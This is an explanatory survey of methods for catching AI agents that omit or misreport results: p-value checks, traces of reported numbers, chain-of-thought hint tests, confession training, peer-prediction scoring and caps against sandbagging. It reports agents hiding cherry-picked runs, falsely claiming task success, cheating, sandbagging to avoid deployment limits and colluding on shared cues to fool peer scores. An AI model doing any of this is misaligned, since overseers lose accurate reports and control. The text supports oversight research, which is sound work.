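If nobody kept a log, an overseer with many reported results can look for a cut-off. When all the reported p-values are below 0.05, something has probably filtered out the rest, but the effects may still be real. The way the values are distributed below the cut-off helps to settle that:

| How the agent's results arose | Share of reported p-values between 0.025 and 0.05 |
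|---|---|
| Real effects, each with an 80% chance of detection | 11% |
| No real effects, smallest p-value from each batch of 20, if below 0.05 | 38% |
| No real effects, every p-value below 0.05 | 50% |

Real effects mostly produce very small p-values, while the p-values of false successes are spread more evenly. The middle row shows that an agent can make its false successes look somewhat better by reporting only the best result from each batch.

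A long run of successes can also suggest that a report omits failures. If 30 experiments each have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, all 30 will succeed only about 0.1% of the time, so a report of 30 successes and no failures probably omits some failures even if every effect is real. With a 95% chance of detection, all 30 would succeed 21% of the time, so the overseer needs a good estimate of how sensitive the experiments are. Neither this check nor the table is much help in judging a single result.

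### What research agents leave out

In a test called InnovationEval, the research group Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training technique comparable to one in a recent paper the agents had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best efforts reached 15% of that technique's performance gain. According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), the agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Their transcripts show that they were aware of this selection, but they disclosed it only in passing or not at all, so they were withholding information.

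As with the noised copies of a model, picking the best of many runs inflates the score. If identical runs have a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 20 averages nearly two points above the mean. In InnovationEval, little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed selection that the task didn't allow.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues looked for a different fault, unsupported numbers, in submissions from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed an integrity check by a language-model judge. Two annotators traced 256 numbers from 18 submissions through the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in those files but came from a different experiment, measure or run than the one reported.

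Simply searching the files for each reported number missed 87–95% of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around matching numbers in the result files. It certifies a number only if the match is good and better than the matches for ten slightly different numbers. In one paper, the value 0.1000 matched 24 entries in the agent's files, but the closest match was a configuration setting, so the checker didn't certify it. Annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers the checker certified. They could also trace most of those it didn't, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not evidence of misconduct.

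Numbers from the wrong run may reflect carelessness. Tracing reported numbers back to the log can't by itself find missing ones. To look for omissions, an overseer should take each result in the log and check where the report accounts for it.

Checking a report against a complete record can also clear an agent of suspicion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the raw model calls and code behind two agent-written papers and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results, although seven of 11 people had expected them to cherry-pick or search for significance. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents report selectively.

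Omissions may be more common when agents fail. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples and Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, though none of the successes could be verified. The gap between claimed and verified success closed when the system enforced verification instead of relying on the prompt to ask for it.

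Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training agents to win human approval concentrates their errors where reviewers are least likely to notice them. If so, an overseer who always checks the headline result will see a part of the work with unusually few errors. Closely inspecting some logged runs chosen at random would give a more representative view.

### Does stated reasoning mention what drove the answer?

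Many models write out their reasoning before answering, but they control what they write, so the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer. To check for such omissions, researchers ask the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert prefers option D. If the hint changes the model's answer, a complete account of its reasoning should mention the hint. Because the researchers added the hint themselves, they have a record of one influence that doesn't depend on the model's account.

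Suppose a model chooses D on 20 of 200 questions without the hint and on 90 with it. Leaving aside chance variation, the hint changed at least 70 answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in only 30 of the 90 cases, the hint changed at least 40 answers without being mentioned.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had influenced them, acknowledging some types as little as 25% of the time. A companion study of 12 open-weight models and six types of hint found that the models' thinking and their final answers acknowledged the hint at different rates. An overseer who can read the thinking should therefore check it separately from the answer. These comparisons counted keywords, which is a crude measure because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it relied on it.

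*Lie to Me* (2026) describes another method, in which researchers cut the written reasoning short, add mistakes to it or paraphrase it. If the answer stays the same after they add a serious mistake to a step, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Neither this method nor hint tests give a full list of influences, and hint tests cover only the influences that researchers thought to plant.

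### Training models to admit faults separately

Developers can also train a model to report its own faults in a separate statement. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a factual question and then truthfully said whether its answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers then gave the model much longer tasks with a second objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost more, and told it to keep that objective secret.

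When questioned directly, the original model never admitted to having a secret objective. The retrained model nearly always did, and when it had no such objective, it falsely admitted to one at most 1% of the time. Further questions recovered 28–100% of the details, depending on the task. The training did not make the model less likely to pursue the secret objective. It taught the model to disclose what its prompt told it to do, whether or not the model had done it, so the result may not apply to shortcuts that a model chose for itself.

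OpenAI trains models to write a *confession*, a separate statement rewarded only for honesty. Admitting a shortcut doesn't reduce the model's reward on the original task. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes a writing task with a set number of words in each sentence. The same weak judge graded the answers and the confessions, and the model learned to fool it by putting false word counts after its sentences. Admitting to a wrong count is easier than writing a sentence of the right length, and as training went on, the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100% even though the judge missed more of these failures in the answers.

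In most of their other tests, training made the model more likely to list its bad behaviour as a failure to meet an objective. In the sandbagging test, training appeared to have the opposite effect. The model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid scoring above 50%, which would have prevented its deployment. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline, but an overseer investigating sandbagging most needs to know why the model gave wrong answers. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly when asked about a fault but fail to mention faults that nobody thought to ask about.

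A confession also comes from the agent, so a denial is weak evidence that nothing is missing. An admission is more useful because it often gives the overseer something specific to check. If the agent admits that it dropped a run, for example, the overseer can look for that run in the log.

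## Comparing reports from several models on the same material

An overseer often needs a judgement that no log of an agent's actions contains, such as whether a program has a flaw. If nobody knows the answer, the overseer can give the same program to a second model and compare the two reports. One method for comparing them is *peer prediction*, which economists developed for uses such as peer grading and online reviews. It scores a report by how much that report reveals about someone else's report on the same material.

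### Scoring one report against another

Suppose two models inspect the same programs. Each has a verdict that is right 90% of the time, their mistakes are independent, and both report honestly. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of programs. If the overseer instead pairs the first model's report on one program with the second model's report on another, they agree only 50% of the time. The difference, 0.32, is the amount of information the reports share, measured by total variation:

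$$I_{TV}=\frac12\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|$$

$P(x,y)$ is the probability that the first model reports $x$ and the second reports $y$. It is 0.41 for each of the two ways the models can agree and 0.09 for each of the two ways they can disagree. If the reports were unrelated, it would be 0.25 for every combination.

If the first model flips one verdict in four, it agrees with the second on 66% of programs and the score falls to 0.16. The data-processing inequality holds for this measure too, so a model can never raise its score by only processing its own verdict. The second model can be weaker than the first. If the second model reports honestly and is right 70% of the time, the first scores 0.16 when it reports its verdicts unchanged and 0.08 when it flips a quarter of them. With 200 pairs of reports on the same program and 200 mismatched pairs, the standard error of the score is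 about 0.05.

You can't tell from a low score alone what caused it. An honest but weak model that is right 70% of the time also scores 0.16 against the 90% peer, and so does the selective model that mentions half of the flaws it suspects. A model that always inverts its verdict still scores the full 0.32, because agreeing with the peer on 18% of programs is as far from chance as agreeing on 82%.

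Peer scores are more useful when the overseer can compare two behaviours. If a model's choices about which programs to patch score 0.32 against the peer's reports, and its own reports score 0.16, its choices share information with the peer's reports that its own reports lack. This is the earlier comparison of two tasks, but without the need for an answer key. The peer's reports also help the overseer find individual omissions. Of the programs that the peer flags, an honest 90% model would flag 82%, and the selective model flags 41%. The overseer can inspect by hand the programs that the peer flags and the model doesn't.

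### Findings that no peer can confirm

Suppose half of all programs are sound, a quarter have an obvious flaw and a quarter have a subtle one. A strong model detects both kinds, but its peer detects only the obvious flaws. If the strong model reports every flaw, the two agree on 75% of programs, compared with 50% for mismatched pairs, so it scores the difference, 0.25. If it withholds the subtle flaws, which the overseer doesn't know about, the two agree on every program, compared with 62.5% for mismatched pairs, and its score rises to 0.375.

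The data-processing inequality still holds, because the strong model's signal had three values and the yes-or-no form had already merged two of them. If the form lets the model name the kind of flaw, full reporting also scores 0.375, so leaving out the subtle flaws no longer raises the score, but it still doesn't lower it.

*Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that mechanisms that make honesty optimal for a two-valued signal usually stop doing so when the signal is a point on a scale and the report must be "high" or "low". Someone whose signal falls near the threshold may then gain by misreporting.

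### Agreeing about something else

Two models can also score well without looking for flaws. Suppose both report a flaw whenever a file is longer than the median. They agree on every program and score 0.5, compared with 0.32 for two honest models, although file length may have nothing to do with flaws. If only one model in an honest pair switches to file length, its score falls to zero, so neither has an incentive to switch alone. But two models that already use file length also have no incentive to start looking for flaws.

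*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that a scoring rule can't remove this problem if it uses only the reports and doesn't know in advance how the wanted signal behaves. Such a rule can't tell the wanted signal from an irrelevant one that the reporters share, so it can't guarantee that honest reporting scores best. In the paper's example, students grade each other's essays, and the irrelevant signal is the length and formatting, which they can see at a glance.

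*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which online workers played a very simple peer-prediction game over many rounds and could see their potential earnings. They quickly began to coordinate on untruthful reports that paid more. People with no incentive to be truthful reported truthfully more often than those the mechanism was supposed to encourage.

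Testing models on a few programs with known answers shows whether they rely on a shared cue such as file length, since models that do will be right about half the time. Gao and colleagues found that, for every applicable peer-prediction rule they knew of, rewarding only agreement with trusted checks required fewer of those checks than adding the peer comparison.

### A score that four programs can estimate

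Total variation is easy to understand, but no formula applied to a fixed number of reports gives its exact value on average, and the same is true of ordinary mutual information. The probability of any particular sequence of $d$ pairs of reports is a product of $d$ entries of the joint table, so the average of anything computed from those pairs is a polynomial in the entries, of degree at most $d$. Neither measure is a polynomial, because total variation uses absolute values and mutual information uses logarithms.

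*Determinant mutual information*, which Yuqing Kong introduced in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), is a polynomial. For yes-or-no reports, write the joint probabilities as a table $U$ and take the square of its determinant, here scaled so that the highest possible score is 1:

$$U=\begin{pmatrix}0.41&0.09\\0.09&0.41\end{pmatrix},\qquad 16(\det U)^2=16\,(0.41^2-0.09^2)^2\approx0.41$$

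When one model flips a quarter of its verdicts, the score falls to 0.10. Processing a report multiplies $U$ by a garbling table whose determinant lies between −1 and 1, so processing can't raise the score.

To estimate the score from four programs, the overseer counts the pairs of reports on two of them in one table and those on the other two in a second table. The two groups are independent, so the product of the tables' determinants has an average proportional to $(\det U)^2$. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, improve on this by averaging over every way of splitting the programs. With four programs, their version takes only three values:

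| Reports on four programs | Score | Frequency, both honest at 90% | Frequency, one degraded to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on all four, or disagree on all four, with each model giving each answer twice | 8/3 | 17.0% | 7.6% |
| Each of the four combinations of answers once | −4/3 | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| Anything else | 0 | 79.7% | 84.8% |
| Average score | | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The score is exact on average, but one batch gives little information because most batches score zero whatever the models do. An overseer who only wants to measure shared information can use hundreds of programs and tolerate a small bias. Unbiased estimates matter more when the score is also used as a reward.

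Aznag and colleagues prove in August 2026 that a score needs at least four programs to be zero on average for independent reports, never reward garbling by either model, and still be positive for some pair of models. For yes-or-no reports, the average score is a polynomial that must have $\det U$ as a factor, because it is zero when the reports are independent. The average score can't be negative, but $\det U$ can, so the polynomial must contain the factor twice. Its degree is therefore at least four, and estimating it takes at least four programs. With four or five programs, every score that qualifies is a multiple of determinant mutual information. With six, others exist, including one that gives extra weight to pairs of models that use one answer more than the other.

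*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) proves that a score of this kind needs $2n$ programs when both models choose among $n$ answers. If one model rates severity from one to five and the other answers yes or no, every such score for the first model must average zero.

Kong also notes that the determinant can be zero even when reports are related. This always happens when two models with independent mistakes can answer "flaw", "no flaw" or "unsure" about a fact with two states. Their joint table is the sum of two tables, one for each state, and within each of those the rows are multiples of each other. The sum of two such tables with three rows always has a determinant of zero, so every pair of models would score zero, including a perfect pair.

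One way around these limits is to let the number of programs vary. In a rule that Aznag and colleagues describe, the overseer keeps adding programs until the first model repeats the answer it gave on the first one. The first model gains a point if the peer's reports on the first and last programs match, and loses a point if the peer's reports on the first two programs match. With yes-or-no reports, this takes three programs on average. Two honest 90% models average 0.20 points, and degrading one of them lowers the average to 0.05. The rule also works when "unsure" is an allowed answer and with answer lists of different lengths.

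All of these results assume that a model treats each program the same way. *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) studies models that see all four programs before answering. Honesty is still a best response if the peer treats each program alike. But two models can ignore the programs and answer "flaw, no flaw, flaw, no flaw" in order. In Frongillo's example, which uses an unscaled score, these models score 1 every time, while two honest models with perfect verdicts average 1/4. Showing each model the programs in a different random order would prevent this, but models could still coordinate on something in the files.

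### Asking a judge whether two reports share a source

Most reports are paragraphs of text, and no overseer can tabulate the joint probabilities of paragraphs. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, hand the comparison to a language model. It sees two texts and decides whether they come from the same source. Some pairs do and others are shuffled, so the researchers know how often the judge is right. The score is

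$$\text{share of real pairs recognised}+\text{share of shuffled pairs recognised}-1$$

which is a lower bound on the total-variation information. A judge in the flaw example could answer "same program" whenever the reports agree. It would recognise 82% of real pairs and 50% of shuffled ones, for a score of 0.32.

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on two translation datasets, seven summarisation datasets and one dataset of scientific paper reviews. For each dataset, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts under about 30 different instructions. Some asked for a faithful text, others for a change of style, a distortion or little effort. The same model judged whether texts shared a source and, for comparison, also acted as an ordinary judge of quality.

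A useful score should be higher for two faithful texts than for a faithful text and a problematic one. The same-source score had an AUROC of 0.70–0.77 on this test in the nine translation and summarisation datasets, but only 0.54 on the reviews. Its average was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for a quality judge that also had access to the source and pooled many comparisons.

The researchers then manipulated summaries of Reddit posts in four ways that preserved the meaning, such as changing the case of every fifth letter or inserting short codes. The AUROC of the same-source score fell from 0.77 to between 0.71 and 0.76. For the quality judge that saw the source, the AUROC was 0.66 without manipulation and between 0.54 and 0.67 with it. For the judge that didn't see the source, it stayed close to 0.5. But all four manipulations raised the same-source scores themselves, probably because the texts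 now shared artificial patterns as well as content.

The average scores by type of text are less encouraging:

| Text | Same-source score | Quality judge with the source | Quality judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summary, by a person | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| News summary, faithful | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| News summary, facts changed | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| News summary, invented conspiracy | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
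| News summary, little effort | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Paper review, faithful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Paper review, results misstated | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Paper review, methods misdescribed | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Paper review, little effort | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The quality judge that didn't see the source scored an invented conspiracy above a human-written summary, and rated reviews that misdescribed a paper's methods as highly as faithful ones. The same-source score detected the misdescribed methods. But it barely distinguished faithful reviews from low-effort ones (0.90 and 0.89), which are the closest case here to reports that leave findings out. A review can mention enough of a paper for a judge to recognise it while omitting most of what the reviewer noticed.

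When Llama-3.3-70B did the judging on two of the datasets, the quality judge that saw the source separated good-faith from problematic texts more clearly than the same-source score did. An overseer who has the source should therefore use both. Robertson and Koyejo did not test one obvious attack, in which a model packs its report with source-specific details, useful or not, to increase the overlap with other reports.

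### How much shared information a sample can certify

They had a theoretical reason for preferring total variation. Suppose an overseer wants to say, with confidence $1-\delta$, that two sources of reports share at least a certain amount of information. The overseer assumes nothing about how the reports are distributed and uses only the pattern of repeats among $N$ pairs. Robertson and Koyejo prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta-1/k$ for any whole number $k$, the certified amount cannot exceed

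$$\frac{f(M)}{M}+\Big(1-\frac1M\Big)f(0),\qquad M=2kN^2$$

where $f$ is the function that defines the measure. For ordinary mutual information, the ceiling works out as $\log_2 M$ bits. For total variation, whose maximum is 1, it is $1-1/M$.

The proof compares the true distribution with a simpler one that has only $M$ possible outcomes. If the true distribution contains very many rare pairs, a sample of $N$ pairs will probably contain no repeats among them. The simpler distribution would produce the same pattern, so a valid lower bound can't exceed the information in the simpler distribution.

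With 200 pairs and $k=10$, the ceiling is just under 20 bits, even if the reports share thousands of bits. Raising it to 40 bits takes about a thousand times as many pairs. The ceiling doesn't matter in the flaw example, because a yes-or-no report carries at most one bit, but a long technical report might contain hundreds of bits. A judge that understands the text can use more than the pattern of repeats, so the theorem doesn't limit what it can notice.

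The ceiling for total variation is almost 1 after a few dozen pairs, but the measure stops rising once the judge can match every report to its source. A report that names the program and one flaw may reach the maximum as easily as one that lists twenty flaws. An overseer looking for omissions should therefore ask about one finding at a time, for example whether two reports agree about each function in the program, so that an omission can lower the score.

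### Weak models as experts

In January 2026, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used a different judge, a weak model they call the expert. The expert estimates the probability of one participant's answer, reads another participant's answer, and estimates the probability again. The second participant's score is the improvement:

$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer})$$

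With a perfectly calibrated expert, the average is the ordinary mutual information between the answers. Two honest models that are each right 90% of the time would share 0.32 bits, and degrading one of them to 70% would reduce that to 0.08 bits. The 0.32 matches the total-variation score only by coincidence.

The models had between 135 million and 405 billion parameters and answered about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. The scores did not use the correct answers. In the main training experiment, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer scores. The second step restored most of the model's lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter quality judge worked less well.

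They also ran pairs of identical models, telling one to be honest and the other to deceive. The honest one scored higher on 80% of questions when a 360-million-parameter expert assessed a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. This figure ranged from 44% to 81% across all pairings of expert and participant, so the choice of expert matters a lot.

Smaller experts often did better. Quality judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5–20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can work out the answer alone gains little from reading another's, so honest and deceptive answers earn similar scores, whereas one that can't will predict much better after reading an honest answer. The correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter expert but −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter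 one. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to near zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. An overseer should try several experts on questions with known answers before relying on one.

Their basic theorem states that honest answering is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium has a higher payoff. It assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, so they agree on how likely every combination of answers is. It also assumes that each participant has only a single private answer, which rules out the irrelevant cues in Gao and colleagues' proof.

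A second theorem drops the shared prior if everyone's beliefs come from the same population and don't differ too much. It needs a large crowd. The required number of participants, and of experts, is

$$\frac{16(I_0+L_0)}{\epsilon}\log\!\Big(\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}+\frac{|\mathcal A|}{\delta}\Big)$$

where $I_0$ and $L_0$ limit how much beliefs can vary, $\epsilon$ is the most anyone could gain by lying, $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With $I_0+L_0=5$, $\epsilon=0.5$, four possible answers and $\delta=0.05$, the formula gives 720 of each. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence in its own right and doesn't follow from the theorem.

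Neither theorem covers collusion. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones when at least two participants were deceptive. A smaller expert was more resistant to deception, though results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply the determinant score to language models that judge whether another model's answers are right. They report accuracy more than 10% higher than existing methods. Their system also takes a majority vote among the judges and adjusts the answering model to match it, so the scores may account for only part of the gain.

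### When another observer helps

Adding more models doesn't necessarily add information. In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran proves that another observer lets a group tell more cases apart only if it can distinguish two cases that no current member can. Suppose one reviewer can tell memory flaws from everything else, and another can tell access flaws from everything else. Together they can distinguish sound programs, memory flaws and access flaws. A third reviewer who can only tell flawed programs from sound ones adds nothing, however reliable. Running the same reviewer repeatedly also adds nothing, and similar reviewers add little.

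Real verdicts contain mistakes, so a second model that looks for the same flaws can still be valuable if its mistakes are its own. Models that learned from the same data may share mistakes, for instance by treating a harmless function as dangerous because many online tutorials do. For two models that are each right 90% of the time, the effect is as follows:

| Programs on which both are wrong | They agree on | Total-variation score | Right when they agree |
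|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 82% | 0.32 | 98.8% |
| 5% (half of each model's mistakes shared) | 90% | 0.40 | 94.4% |
| 10% (identical verdicts) | 100% | 0.50 | 90% |

The peer score rises as the second model becomes less useful. Two copies of a model that is right only 70% of the time would also score 0.5, well above two independent models that are right 90% of the time. A high score is therefore reassuring only if the overseer has reason to think the models make different mistakes.

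Judges can also share blind spots with the models they assess. Mahran cites evidence that a language model gives higher scores to candidates whose mistakes resemble its own. In Robertson and Koyejo's main experiments, the same model wrote and judged every text, so we can't tell from them how the method would perform with independent authors. Qiu and colleagues repeated their test with participants from three model families and found the same advantage for small experts.

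An overseer can measure how much two models' mistakes overlap by testing them on programs with known answers. If each model is wrong about 40 of 400 programs, independent mistakes would overlap on about 4 programs. If they overlap on 20, the second model is a much weaker check than its accuracy suggests, and a less accurate model with different training may be a better choice. Some overlap is normal even without shared training, because some programs are hard for every model.

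## Designing rules under which withholding does not pay

An overseer who decides what happens after a report can try to remove the model's reason to withhold. If a low score on a hacking test leads to wider access, a model trying to gain access has a reason to fail. Changing the rule could remove that reason even if nobody finds out whether the model would have failed on purpose.

In September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues set out a theory of rules under which an AI gains nothing by withholding what it knows. They describe an AI by its *type*, which consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its prior beliefs about the state, and the channel through which it learns more. The AI knows its type and the overseer doesn't.

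### What a model can pass for

In this theory, one type can pass for another if it can take every action the other can and its channel is at least as high in the Blackwell order. The model with the 90% verdict can pass for the honestly weak model by flipping a quarter of its verdicts, but the weak model can't pass for the stronger one. The Blackwell order leaves some pairs of channels unranked, and in those cases neither model can pass for the other, even if one channel carries more bits.

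A model can hide an ability it has but can't fake one it lacks, so no test lets an overseer reserve access for weak models. *Probabilistic Verification in Mechanism Design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019) gives the example of a test that one type of agent can always pass and another always fails. The owner of a prize can reserve it for the type that can pass, but not for the type that always fails, because the first type can fail on purpose.

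Aims differ from abilities because a model with bad aims can claim to have good ones. Bergemann and colleagues study AIs that are equally capable but have different aims, and that can claim any aims they like. As long as the differences are moderate, a single limit on what all of them may do works at least as well as any set of limits that depends on the aims they claim.

### Why the overseer can look only at honest rules

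A rule can depend on anything the AI does before deployment, including how it performs on tests, in interviews and on probation. The overseer responds with instructions, rewards and prohibitions, and the AI then receives its private signal and acts. Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* for this setting. If some rule can produce an outcome, so can a rule under which the AI reveals its type honestly and follows its instructions.

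*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (2020) has a short proof for the simplest case, in which an applicant can leave items out of a file and is either accepted or rejected. If applicants leave out whatever hurts them, any rule can be replaced with one that accepts a complete file whenever the old rule would have accepted some trimmed version of it. The same applicants succeed, and none gains by trimming. Under such a rule for AI, a model that shows its full ability gets whatever it could have obtained by showing less.

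The rule must therefore leave a strong model at least as well off, by its own standards, when it is honest as when it poses as a weak one. It must also deal with a model that lies first and disobeys later, for example by failing a test to obtain wide permissions and then using the ability it hid. The theorem shows that honesty is one equilibrium, but dishonest equilibria may also exist, and Bergemann and colleagues leave the design of rules that exclude them to later work.

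### A cap on permissions

Their sandbagging example shows how large the price can be. To put it in terms of programs, suppose an AI repairs code, and the share of a program that needs rewriting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The AI sees the right share, $\theta$, but prefers to rewrite $b$ more than that, where $b$ is its *bias*. Its capability $c$ is the largest share it is able to rewrite. The overseer never learns the right share and can only set a cap, $\bar a$, on how much the AI may rewrite. The AI then rewrites

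$$\min\{\theta+b,\;c,\;\bar a\}$$

and the overseer's loss is the squared difference from $\theta$.

Start with an overseer who knows $b$ and $c$. Raising the cap slightly helps with programs that need more rewriting than the cap allows, and does harm where the AI was going to overshoot. For a cap above $b$, the net benefit per unit is

$$2\int_{\bar a-b}^{1}(\theta-\bar a)\,d\theta=(1-\bar a)^2-b^2$$

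which is zero at $\bar a=1-b$. An AI with a bias of 40 percentage points should get a cap of 60%, and an unbiased one needs no cap.

Now suppose the overseer has to rely on a test of capability. An AI never prefers a tighter cap, and it can score as low as it likes. To get truthful scores, the overseer therefore needs a cap that never tightens as demonstrated capability rises. If a lower score came with a looser cap, a more capable AI would choose that score.

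Bergemann and colleagues allow a continuous range of capabilities, but two are enough to show the effect. Suppose a weaker model can rewrite up to 90% of a program, a stronger one can rewrite up to 100%, and the overseer is equally likely to face either. One model is unbiased and the other has a bias of 40 points.

| Which model is biased | Rule | Weaker model's cap | Stronger model's cap | Average squared error |
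|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stronger | Overseer knows which model it is | 90% | 60% | 0.0375 |
| The stronger | Same caps, assigned by test score | 90% | 90%, by underperforming | 0.0510 |
| The stronger | Best rule with truthful scores | 72% | 72% | 0.0436 |
| The weaker | Overseer knows which model it is | 60% | 100% | 0.0373 |
| The weaker | Best rule with truthful scores | 60% | 100% | 0.0373 |
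| The weaker | One cap for both | 72% | 72% | 0.0436 |

When the stronger model is the biased one, its ideal cap is lower than the weaker model's, so it would underperform on the test to get the looser cap. The overseer's best option is to give both models the same cap, which balances the average squared bias: $(1-\bar a)^2=0.08$, or $\bar a\approx 0.72$. The test then adds nothing, because the overseer could have set that cap without it.

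When the weaker model is the biased one, the ideal caps rise with capability. The stronger model gains nothing by underperforming, and the weaker one would gain from the looser cap but can't pass the test for it. Evaluation therefore achieves as much as full knowledge would.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for any bias that steadily rises or falls with capability. If the bias peaks in the middle, the best rule is a mixture. For example, suppose there is a third model between the other two, only this middle model is biased, by 40 points, and all three are equally likely. The two weaker models then share the 72% cap, and the strongest, which can prove that it is neither of them, gets 100%.

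All of this requires the overseer to know how bias varies with capability, which nobody has established for real models. Suppose the overseer believes that stronger models are better aligned and sets caps of 60% and 100%, but the stronger model is the biased one. Neither model will have a reason to sandbag, so both will take the test honestly, but the rule will give the biased model the most freedom. The average error will be 0.0693, worse than any row in the table.

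### When a high score costs access

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have policies that set stricter safety requirements for deploying models that score higher on capability evaluations. If those requirements delay or restrict a model, it can gain from a low score. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) calculates how far an AI would underperform in such a case.

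An AI with capability $\eta$ chooses a score $a$ no higher than $\eta$, and underperforming costs it $(\eta-a)^2/2$. With probability $\omega$ the score affects deployment, and each extra point then lowers the chance of deployment by $\nu$. The AI values deployment at $B$ and discounts the future by $\delta$. Lowering the score a little more costs $\eta-a$ and gains $\delta B\omega\nu$, so the AI stops when the two are equal:

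$$\eta-a=\delta B\,\omega\,\nu$$

unless the score reaches zero first. With $\delta B=1$ and $\nu=0.4$, an AI capable of 0.9 scores 0.9 if nobody uses the result, 0.7 if the result counts half the time, and 0.5 if it always counts.

Using the score more often would make the published evaluation more informative in Blackwell's sense if the AI's performance stayed fixed, but the AI adjusts its performance to how people will use the score. In Tian's formula, every AI subtracts the same amount from its score, so an overseer who knew the amount could add it back. If AIs value deployment differently, a score of 0.7 could come from an AI whose true level is 0.7 or from one concealing a level of 0.9, and the overseer can't tell which.

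### When the model controls the message

Sometimes the overseer cannot set a cap and must act on whatever the model chooses to say. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (June 2026), Yachbes and Tardos studied how much a person can learn in that position. In their model, a person guesses the answers to $n$ yes-or-no questions and wants as many right as possible. An AI has all the answers, and its objective is to get the person to guess "yes" as often as possible. It commits to a policy for choosing messages, and the person knows both the policy and the prior odds.

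Suppose 40% of programs are sound and a person must judge whether each one is. Without the AI, the person calls every program flawed and is right 60% of the time. The AI knows which programs are sound, but wants as many accepted as possible. Its best policy is to approve every sound program and two thirds of the flawed ones. Half of the approved programs are then sound, which is just enough for the person to accept them, assuming they accept when the odds are even. The person now calls 80% of programs sound and is still right only 60% of the time.

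Yachbes and Tardos prove that the same thing happens with any number of independent questions. When the answers are correlated, the person may gain, but only up to a limit. If $R_0$ is the number they would expect to get right from prior knowledge alone, then under any policy that is best for the AI they get at most

$$\frac{n+R_0}{2}$$

right. That is halfway between prior knowledge and a perfect score. Because $R_0$ is at least $n/2$, it is never more than 3/2 of $R_0$. The 3/2 is a ceiling on the gain and guarantees nothing. The only guarantee is that someone who knows the policy does no worse than $R_0$, since they can ignore the message.

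The proof uses the conflict between the AI's interest in guesses of "sound" and the person's interest in accuracy. Each program scores one point if the person's guess is right and one if the guess is "sound". The total is at most 2 for a sound program and 1 for a flawed one, so beyond a certain number, extra guesses of "sound" must reduce accuracy. The AI can always get many such guesses by using a decoy. It draws a second, imaginary set of answers from the prior and presents both sets without saying which is real. Each set is equally likely to be real, so the person guesses "sound" for any program that is sound in either set. If 40% of programs are sound, the average score is at most 1.4 and the decoy gets the AI a guess of "sound" on 64% of all programs, so the person's accuracy is at most 1.4 − 0.64 = 76%. The AI's best policy gets at least as many guesses of "sound", so the same limit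 applies. Repeating the calculation for every possible proportion of sound programs gives the general limit.

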